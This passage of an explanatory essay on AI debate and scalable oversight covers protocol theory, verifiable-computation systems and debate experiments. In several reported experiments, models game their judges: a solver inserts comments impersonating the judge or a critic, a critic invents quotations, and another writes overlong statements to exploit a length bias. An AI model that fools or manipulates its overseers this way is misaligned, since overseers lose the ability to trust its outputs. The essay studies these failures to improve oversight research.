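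One way to avoid the bound is to know something about how the judgments arise. Li and colleagues doubt that a method like Shamir's for checking a single prover would work for human judgment, because it would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explores such assumptions for a single AI system with no opponent. If the black box is a low-degree polynomial, meaning a function with a simple algebraic formula, the judge needs only one query. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the judge may then have to ask for its value at a point that matches no entry in the database. Someone could calculate that value for a database, but it is hard to see what it would mean to ask a person for a judgment on a question that doesn't exist.

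Their other result makes no assumption about the black box, but requires an argument whose conclusion survives if any small fraction of the answers are wrong. The number of queries is about one divided by that fraction, ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors. This requirement is a form of stability, so the result doesn't get around Li and colleagues' bound. In the example with 66 of 99 papers at each level, overturning the conclusion takes at least 17³, or 4,913, wrong leaves out of 970,299, so a leaf picked uniformly at random is then wrong with a probability of at least 1 in 197. Bob's weighted choice raises this to about 1 in 58. Chen and colleagues do remove the need for a second AI system, and they argue that debate's assumption of two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic.

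A protocol could also make better use of what Bob knows. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he only has to understand how the subclaims support the claim, even if he could answer many of them himself. Barnes hopes for a protocol that identifies cases where the debaters would know where any flaw was. A correct but fragile proof that a number is prime could then win, because mathematicians can usually tell which lemma in such a proof is doubtful.

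*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test Alice on related problems whose solutions he has planted. For example, if Alice claims to know that no interval contains a factor of some large number, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her which intervals contain the product's factors. If she can't say, the judge has reason to distrust her claims about the original number. The essay reports that this works in some cases and fails in others.

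Alice can also look for a more stable argument. The 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes building one by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If the number of pieces is odd and they all hold up, ρ is below 2. But ten studies that share one faulty dataset can all fail together, and the UK AI Security Institute lists how to tell whether evidence is independent as a separate open problem.

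For arguments in which every step has to be right, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims, in a language such as Lean, and debate only the claims that depend on uncertain evidence. A proof checker checks every line, so a million-step proof is no harder to check when every step is essential.

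## Proof systems that were built, and what happened to their constants

Debate is one of several methods by which a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger computer. The other methods also have asymptotic theorems, most of which are older than the debate proposal. Some of these methods now run on real machines, so we can look up their hidden constants. Walfish and Blumberg's survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2015), opens with a goal that four theorists set out in 1991, that a single reliable PC should be able to monitor a herd of supercomputers running unreliable software.

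### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a checker verify a sum of very many terms in a few short exchanges. Suppose Alice claims that the statement "x or y" is true for three of the four ways of setting x and y to 0 (false) or 1 (true). The checker could try all four, but with 100 variables there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases.

The protocol replaces the statement "x or y" with the formula x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Unlike the statement, the formula also has a value when x is 5.

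1. Alice adds up the formula over both values of y and leaves x open. The correct result is x + 1. The checker sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, at which Alice's result equals 6. Alice now has to give the formula for x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. It equals 5 at y = 0 and 1 at y = 1, and these add up to 6.
3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 3. Alice's formula gives −7. The original formula gives 5 + 3 − 15, which is also −7, so the checker accepts.

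If Alice claims that all four cases are true, she has to give a wrong formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so her formula is almost certainly wrong at the random x too. She then has to defend a wrong total in step 2, and the checker catches her in step 3 by computing one value of the original formula. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and choose the random values from so many numbers that she is very unlikely to escape by luck. A sum over 100 variables takes 100 rounds.

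Shamir's single-prover method for PSPACE extends this protocol to chains of "there is" and "for every".

### From theory to working systems

These theorems keep the checker's work small but give little information about how much work the prover must do. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation* (Vu, Setty and colleagues, 2013) describes naive implementations of both interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs as "ludicrously expensive". A checker can test a probabilistically checkable proof by reading it in a few random places.

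Much of the later work builds on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for checking the output of a circuit. For a circuit with S gates, its prover originally needed time polynomial in S. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) reduced this to O(S log S) and described a full implementation. If the original polynomial was S³ and all hidden constants are one, the prover's work for a circuit with a million gates would fall from 10¹⁸ steps to about 2 × 10⁷.

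After that, engineering mattered at least as much as growth rates. Thaler removed the factor log S for circuits with a regular structure, which saves a factor of 20 at a million gates if the constants are equal. According to *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), a parallel implementation had already made the prover 40 to 100 times faster without changing the growth rate.

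Some systems also require a large amount of work that stays the same however many computations are checked. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) compares two implementations. One saves the checker time even on a single computation, while the other does so only if the checker verifies several dozen computations together. Both meet the theoretical goal of a checker who does less work than the prover, but only the first helps someone who wants to check one answer.

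Progress was slower than these speedups might suggest. The summary of *Scaling proof-based verifiable computation*, a New York University project that began in July 2015, calls the existing systems "still not practical in the normal sense".

### Proving what a language model computed

A company that sells access to a language model could secretly run a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof lets the customer check that a particular model produced a particular text. The proof isn't evidence that the text is true, so it doesn't replace debate, but it is a good test of the resources needed to prove large computations.

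In February 2025, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, in *Verde*, put the cost of computing such a proof at no less than 10,000 times the cost of the program itself. In November 2026, two systems reported factors below 100:

- FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.
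- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 41 to 50 times for a model with 32.5 billion parameters on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor. Processing 4,096 tokens (word fragments) took 1.86 seconds, and proving the result took 92.5 seconds, or about 6.4 cents' worth of rented computing.

The machines, models and statements differ, so the ratio between the 2025 and 2026 figures is only a rough measure of progress. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system, but some of that speedup comes from a faster processor. Sable's overhead factor also depends on the baseline, and is about 90 when the baseline is faster serving software that rounds differently.

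In theory, the prover's time in systems like Sable is roughly proportional to the size of the computation, so the constant matters most. The constant stayed between 41 and 50 when the number of tokens quadrupled. But someone who wants just one proof also has to wait for setup. On a machine that had never run Sable before, the first proof took 1,530 seconds, mostly to compile the software. FlashProve needs 2,324 seconds to fingerprint its model before it can prove anything, about ten times as long as it then takes to prove a batch of 24 prompts.

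Sable's checker takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, which is longer than the graphics processor took to run the model. A fairer comparison would run the model on one core too. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.7 × 10¹⁴ in total, so a core that does 10¹¹ operations a second would need about 44 minutes.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives two reasons for the remaining overhead. Proofs use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, which AI chips do badly, and they must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the prover can work through it one layer at a time. VeriLoRA, the system that produces this proof, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

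Sable also uses a theorem that stops applying above a certain size. Its proof checks that certain values all appear in a table of allowed values by counting how often each value occurs. The counts are taken modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so if a forbidden value occurs exactly as many times as that prime, its count is zero and the proof fails to detect it. A small model never makes that many lookups, but a sequence of 16,384 tokens requires about 720 billion, so Solberg splits them into batches of at most 1.07 billion.

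### IP = PSPACE in practice

Shamir's theorem about a single prover, IP = PSPACE, also has a working implementation. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses it to certify the output of programs that decide logical formulas with chains of "there is" and "for every", like the formula that describes a debate.

Couillard and colleagues argue that the theorem was neglected because its prover is too slow. A proof about growth rates can let the honest prover list every combination of true and false, but this is impractical for even moderately large formulas. Practical solvers avoid the full list, for example by using binary decision diagrams, which store identical parts of it only once. Couillard and colleagues found that a solver based on these diagrams already produces the polynomials the prover needs as it runs, so their prover only has to evaluate them at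 the points the checker picks.

On a machine with an Intel Xeon E7-8857 processor, the prover's part took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams. For the largest version of a domino game, solving and certifying took 25 seconds and checking took about one second. A rival solver needed 81 minutes to solve the same game and write a conventional proof, which then took 86 minutes to check. (The rival's software is in Python, which explains part of the gap.)

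They also bound the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. It is at most 4n|φ|/|F|, where n is the number of variables, |φ| is the size of the formula and |F| is the number of values the checker can choose from, here 2⁶¹ − 1. For 100 variables and a formula of size 10,000, the bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹².

PSPACE problems are still hard to solve. With a limit of ten minutes, the new solver finished 96 of 172 test formulas, and the best of the three other solvers finished 98. If the diagrams become too large, the solver produces no answer to certify. But the implementation shows that certifying an answer can take little more computation than finding it, if the prover follows an algorithm people would use anyway.

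### Two servers and a referee

Refereed delegation, by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, is the most similar of these methods to debate. A client gives the same program to two servers. If their results differ, a referee uses bisection to find the first step on which they disagree and runs that step. The client gets the right result as long as one server is honest. If both are dishonest, the referee may expose one of them and accept the other's wrong result.

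Arun and colleagues recount that this idea became the basis of dispute games on blockchains, including Arbitrum and Optimism. The referee is a program on the blockchain, where computation is expensive, so the system normally accepts a posted result unless somebody challenges it in time.

Deadlines then matter as much as the number of rounds. Suppose a disputed computation has a trillion steps and each side may take up to an hour per round. Halving the disputed stretch each round takes 40 rounds, so the dispute can last 80 hours. If the servers instead split it into 100 parts each round, the dispute takes six rounds and at most 12 hours. This adds little text, because the servers exchange only short fingerprints.

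Verde applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. For a disputed training run, it works in two phases:

1. The servers send fingerprints of the model at regular points in the training, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The servers rerun the stretch before it and save the model more often, until they have isolated a single training step.
2. The servers send fingerprints of every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, carries it out.

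With 100 saved points per level, three levels are enough for a million training steps. The servers rerun about 1 percent of the training, but they need a few terabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 20 points per level, they need five levels and rerun about 5 percent of the training, but a few hundred gigabytes of storage are enough. In either case, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

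The largest overhead comes from getting honest servers to produce identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ usually comes out as 0, and 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 1. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can end up with different models. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. On an A100 processor, it made training a model with a billion parameters 67 percent slower. On the older T4, the overhead was 374 percent.

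The table compares these overheads with those of cryptographic proofs. The figures for Verde include both servers but not the small overhead of rerunning disputed stretches.

| System | Computation | Processor | Cost relative to the plain computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE solver (2023) | Deciding logical formulas | Intel Xeon E7-8857 | 2.8 times for the prover's part |
| Verde (2025) | Training, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 3.3 times |
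| Verde (2025) | Training, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 9.5 times |
| Sable (2026) | Running a model, 32.5 billion parameters | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve (2026) | Running a model, 400 billion parameters | H100 | 70 to 95 times |
| VeriLoRA (in the 2026 survey) | Fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | A100 | About 1,000 times |

For neural networks, a second server is thus much cheaper than a cryptographic proof, if the client can find two servers that won't collude.

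### Why the algebra fails for human judgment

Sumcheck works for "x or y" because the checker can write the statement as a formula and calculate its value at x = 5 and y = 3. Suppose instead that a contract has two optional clauses, x and y, and Alice claims that people would judge three of its four possible versions to be fair. The first two steps of the protocol work as before, but in step 3 the checker needs a value at x = 5 and y = 3, which don't correspond to any contract that people could judge.

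The value still exists mathematically. Let f be 1 for a version that people judge fair and 0 for any other. The simplest formula that matches all four judgments has the value

8 f(0,0) − 12 f(0,1) − 10 f(1,0) + 15 f(1,1)

at that point. To calculate it, the checker has to ask for all four judgments, so the protocol saves nothing. With 20 optional clauses, there would be more than a million. The proof systems that companies already use have the same limitation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that none of them can be taken off the shelf for computations that call a black box.

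Better algebra can't fully solve this. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that uses a black box. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 100 of its clauses are fair, and exactly one is unfair. Alice says that all are fair. A judge who asks people about 50 random clauses will miss the unfair one half the time. Alice has no reason to point it out, but Bob does, and if he names the clause, a single human judgment is enough to show that the contract is unacceptable.

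Bisection therefore still works with human judgment, but the low overhead of refereed delegation doesn't automatically carry over. Both servers in Verde can carry out every step of the program, so an honest server always knows where its rival went wrong, whereas neither debater knows where the error is in an obfuscated argument. Verde also needs honest servers to produce identical results, down to the last bit. It ensures this by fixing the order of additions, but there is no similar fix for people who disagree about whether a clause is fair.

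### A single prover with human judgment

Chen and colleagues need only one prover for some computations that query a black box, including those they call robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. If one answer determines the next question, the result must also stay the same despite the changes a wrong answer causes later in the computation.

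Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works roughly as follows:

1. Alice writes down every question that the computation asks people, with the answers she expects, and sends the judge a fingerprint of the list.
2. She gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with these answers, produces the result she claims.
3. The judge picks entries at random and puts those questions to people.

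The proof in step 2 doesn't need a formula for human judgment, because the answers are already on the list. If Alice's result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong too. With ε = 10 percent, 44 random checks find a wrong answer 99 percent of the time. With ε = 1 percent, it takes 459. For a review with 500 human judgments, that saves hardly anything, and even a judge who never checks the same entry twice would need 267. (These numbers cover only the random checks and not the chance of error in the cryptographic proof.)

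Chen and colleagues find it natural to assume robustness, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against occasional human errors, but it doesn't always help the judge. In the contract with 100 clauses, Alice needs one wrong answer in 100 to change the result. If nine people judge each clause and all nine agree, she needs five wrong answers out of 900. The share she needs falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent, so random checks are less likely to catch her.

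The fingerprint and the cryptographic proof are secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it needs more rounds and, if the questions depend on one another, more human judgments. If the hidden factors are all one, a computation with ε = 1 percent and three levels of dependent questions takes 300 judgments instead of 100.

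They report no running times. The cryptographic proof would probably be practical for a literature review, where the computer does little apart from keeping track of people's answers. Even if the proof took 50 times as much work as the plain computation, as in Sable, the total would be small. It would take much more computation if the process being proved included running a large model many times.

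Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by letting the judge return the AI system to an earlier state and ask it something else. They have tried this method with an image classifier in place of human judgment. Their theorem requires robustness only on the input the judge is checking, which suits someone with a single question. But the judge's computer first has to process a description of the whole computation, which takes roughly as long as running the computation once. Guan and colleagues expect to spread that work over many questions. An overseer with only one question would still save human judgments, but not computer time.

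## What experiments with debate at fixed sizes show

Researchers have tested debate since 2018, first with small image classifiers and later with people and language models. Each experiment uses questions of a particular size. It can provide evidence about growth only if the researchers measured the effect of increasing something, such as the number of rounds, the strength of the judge or the debaters, or the length of the question.

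### Digits and short stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs see the whole picture, which is hidden from the judge. Each program names a digit, and they then take turns revealing one pixel that isn't blank, until they have revealed four or six in total. The judge is a small neural network, trained beforehand on random pixels, and it picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

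With six random pixels and no debate, the judge names the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In debates with six pixels, the honest program wins 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding rates are 48.2 and 85.2 percent. A picture counts as a win only if the honest program beats all nine possible lies, so the judge doesn't benefit from choosing between two digits instead of ten.

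Much of the gain comes from making the liar name a digit in advance. If the liar wins whenever the judge picks any wrong digit, the honest debater wins only 74.4 percent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. The debaters choose each pixel without any learning, by simulating 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. This is closer to the optimal play in the theorems than anything in the later experiments with language models. But the experiment tested only two debate lengths, too few to establish a trend, and the pictures were always the same size.

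Most of the next experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of several thousand words. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of debate between people significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between language models helped judges who couldn't see the text. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues got more mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

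### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the strength of the models. In their debates, two language models argue for opposing answers over three rounds, and a third model picks the winner. The paper uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

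Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and separate ratings for judging debates and for misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating at a task stays flat until the model is capable enough to attempt it, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. They checked this on a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy, which is to bring the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16.

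On three of the four sets of debate questions, models with higher general ratings were better at judging but no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, ratings for both skills changed little as general ratings rose. This is encouraging for debate, although each set contained only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the model being overseen is 400 points stronger than the overseer. They allowed intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 to 13.5 percent for three other oversight games. But debate's rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right in 50 percent of debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. These estimates are extrapolations,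 because the tested models span only 274 points.

Unlike an asymptotic theorem, a fitted curve like this gives actual success rates, with every constant included, and describes models as they are instead of assuming perfect play. However, it is only reliable near the measured range. Someone who had tested only mid-level players of the counting game would have fitted a rising line and missed the point where the curve levels off. These curves also don't include the size of the question, so they can't predict whether a judge who does well on a ten-page document would also do well on a 1,000-page one.

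Other researchers have varied the debaters' skill through training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate itself about QuALITY texts. The judge could see only what the debaters quoted from the texts. Versions of the model that won more debates also led the judge to more accurate verdicts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reports that this relationship was significant only for debate, and not for the other methods they tried.

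Stronger debaters don't help every judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One copy of the debater proposes a solution, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues alone. They scored the judge giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

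| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in the judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
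| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in only 16 to 31 percent when it also heard a critic, whose claims it mostly summarised. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

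Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which the two models try to settle their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, the cooperative method scored 6.3 percent higher than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it scored 3.7 and 2.8 percent lower.

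### Adding another round

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement. This made no measurable difference. For the three pairs in which debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

Rebuttals might still be useful in training, because a model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitates training by generating many answers and selecting those that do best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each debate and judges the solution with a single "yes" or "no". The researchers then select the solutions most likely to win and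 count how many are right. The 28 questions, all hard for Sonnet, come from a programming benchmark, a set of visual puzzles and a set of mathematical proofs in Lean.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy, because it favoured solutions that fooled the judge. With a critic, stronger selection improved accuracy, and a rebuttal improved it further. The rebuttal also helped on the puzzles but worsened the results on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. Selecting the best critiques and rebuttals instead of typical ones made little difference overall.

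Deeper debates are expensive to study in this way. The scheme requires about 52,500 calls to the debater, or about $500 per question. Another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise this to more than a million calls and about $10,000. The number of calls grows exponentially with depth because the scheme explores every branch, whereas a single debate of any depth needs only one call per statement.

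Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised the solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

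With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Adding a rebuttal did not help in preliminary tests with this judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations, which often persuaded the judge. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

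These results suggest that an extra round helps most when the judge is easy to fool. They don't indicate how many rounds a harder question would need, because none of the three studies tested more than a few statements per debate or compared short questions with long ones.

### A proven protocol at ten sizes

In the closest thing to a growth experiment so far, Guan and colleagues ran their rewinding protocol, which uses a single AI system instead of a debate, on computations of ten different sizes. A classifier like the one in the 2018 experiment replaced human judgment. Each computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one picture to judge whether each set comes from, say, a 5. It outputs "yes" if more than half of the classifier's answers are "yes". The number of pixel sets quadruples at each step, from 256 to about 67 million.

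They selected 50 pictures for which the smallest computation gave the right digit and changing that result would require changing at least an eighth of the classifier's answers.

| Pixel sets | Questions the judge asks the classifier | Judge's computing time, relative to running the whole computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times |
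| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times |

The figures are medians. The judge asks roughly 76 questions at every size, and the prover's work levels off at about 60 times that of the plain computation. In practice, each question to the classifier would be a call to a large model or a person, so the judge would start saving effort at a much smaller size than in the table.

The judge asks enough questions to keep the chance of missing a false result below about one in a trillion. The formula for that number depends only on the share of answers that would have to change. This share stayed close to 31 percent at every size, so the number of questions stayed flat. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works and that this kind of computation stays equally robust as it grows. Guan and colleagues report only runs with honest provers, so the error rate comes from the proof, not from measurement.

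They also point out that, for these computations, the judge could have estimated the answer without a prover by sampling about as many pixel sets. If 31 percent of the answers would have to change to alter the result, about 81 percent of the pixel sets must favour the right digit. A simple majority among 115 randomly chosen sets is then wrong less than one time in a trillion. A prover is only necessary for computations that do more with the answers, such as using one answer to choose the next question. Guan and colleagues haven't tested any of those.

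### Why these results don't test the theorems

The table compares the experiments that varied the length of the debate, the strength of the models or the size of the task.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Longest exchange | Did they vary the size of the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Number of pixels | 6 pixels | No |
| Engels and colleagues | Strength of judge and debaters | 3 rounds | No |
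| Elasky and colleagues | Models, rebuttals | 2 rounds of speeches | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | Rounds, strength of selection | Solution, critique, rebuttal | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge strength, rounds | Solution, critique, rebuttal | No |
| Guan and colleagues | Size of the computation | Proven protocol with one prover | Yes |

The language-model debates also follow different rules from the debates in the theorems. The judge of a halving debate only has to check one small step, whereas in a free-form debate the critic can say anything and the judge has to decide about the whole answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge has to decide whether the final answer is right. Even after the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the judge may have to solve the problem, because a flawed solution can end with the right number.

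In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a program uses a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In the smallest case that reveals the error, the walk starts in the middle of three points in a row. The correct average is 5 steps, but the formula gives 6. One critic also calculates 6 and finds no fault. Another calculates 4, announces a counterexample, and convinces the judge completely. The judge correctly concludes that the program is wrong, but would have noticed the critic's decisive number was also wrong by checking that step.

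Free-form debate also has weaknesses that the theorems don't cover. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to write very long statements and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A judge program that only checks a single step doesn't have this bias.

For these reasons, an experiment of this kind neither confirms nor refutes any theorem's growth rate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a model with about a billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions, and found that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theorem the estimator, Bob, tries to keep Alice's reward low. More importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training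 reaches one, so the failure is a practical warning about training but doesn't contradict the theorem. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, but results from a model this small, trained for at most 100 iterations, are weak evidence for that.

An experiment at one size couldn't determine a growth rate, even with the right protocol. If a protocol needs 27 human judgments for a certain task, the number could be growing logarithmically, growing linearly or not growing at all. Two sizes aren't enough either. If a task ten times smaller needs 20 judgments, each tenfold increase in size might add seven judgments or multiply the number by 1.35. Three increases from the smaller task would then bring the number to 41 or 49, and ten would bring it to 90 or about 400.

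### An experiment that would measure growth

To measure growth, researchers would have to keep the protocol fixed, increase the task's length tenfold several times, and count judgments and errors at each length.

An expense ledger would be a suitable task. Someone judges whether each entry counts as travel, and a program adds up the travel expenses. The question is whether a claimed total is right. The researchers write entries that almost everyone would classify the same way, so they know the correct total at every length. They use ledgers of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 entries, with the same kinds of entries in each.

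The debaters follow the halving protocol, with Alice stating running totals, until a single entry is left for a person to judge. In half of the debates, Alice has to defend a wrong total, and the researchers train her to win those debates. Without this training, the experiment would measure how much work the protocol takes but not how often it fails.

The table gives the number of rounds and some possible results for debates in which Alice's total is wrong because of one entry. If Bob picks a half with an error 99 percent of the time, his success falls slowly as the ledger grows. In the last column, he picks such a half only 90 percent of the time when the disputed stretch is longer than 10,000 entries, perhaps because he loses track of such long texts.

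| Entries | Rounds | A judge who checks 50 random entries finds the error | Bob wins if he is right 99% of the time | Bob wins if he struggles with long stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 50% | 93% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.5% | 87% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 17 | 0.05% | 84% | 58% |

The two versions of Bob look identical until the last row, so a single tenfold increase isn't enough to tell them apart. About 900 debates with a wrong total at each length would measure Bob's success rate to within roughly three percentage points. With one human judgment per debate, the four lengths would require 3,600 judgments, or 60 hours at a minute each. Measuring how often an honest Alice loses because of her own mistakes would take about as many judgments again, on debates with a correct total.

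The researchers could also count the judgments needed for a fixed level of reliability. Suppose an honest Alice never loses, and Bob's mistakes are independent from one debate to the next. The overseer then has to run the debate twice for each of the two shorter ledgers and three times for each of the two longer ones to bring the chance of accepting a wrong total below 1 percent. If Bob struggles with long stretches, the longest ledger takes six debates. They can compare these counts with the logarithmic growth that the theorem about a judge's queries predicts for some protocols.

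Researchers also have to keep other things the same, including the models, their instructions and any word limits. They should let the debaters' computation grow with the ledger, as the theorems permit, but record it. For a protocol that splits claims into many subclaims, they would also have to keep the stability parameter constant, or the arguments would become more fragile as well as longer. And they should include the judge who checks random entries, so that nobody credits debate with a result that sampling alone could achieve.

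Such an experiment would produce a fitted curve, but with task size on the horizontal axis. The curve's shape would come from the theorem and its constants from the measurements. To extend the curve to a ledger of ten million entries, an overseer would still need a reason to believe that Bob chooses as reliably in longer stretches as in shorter ones. The halving theorem assumes this and does not prove it.
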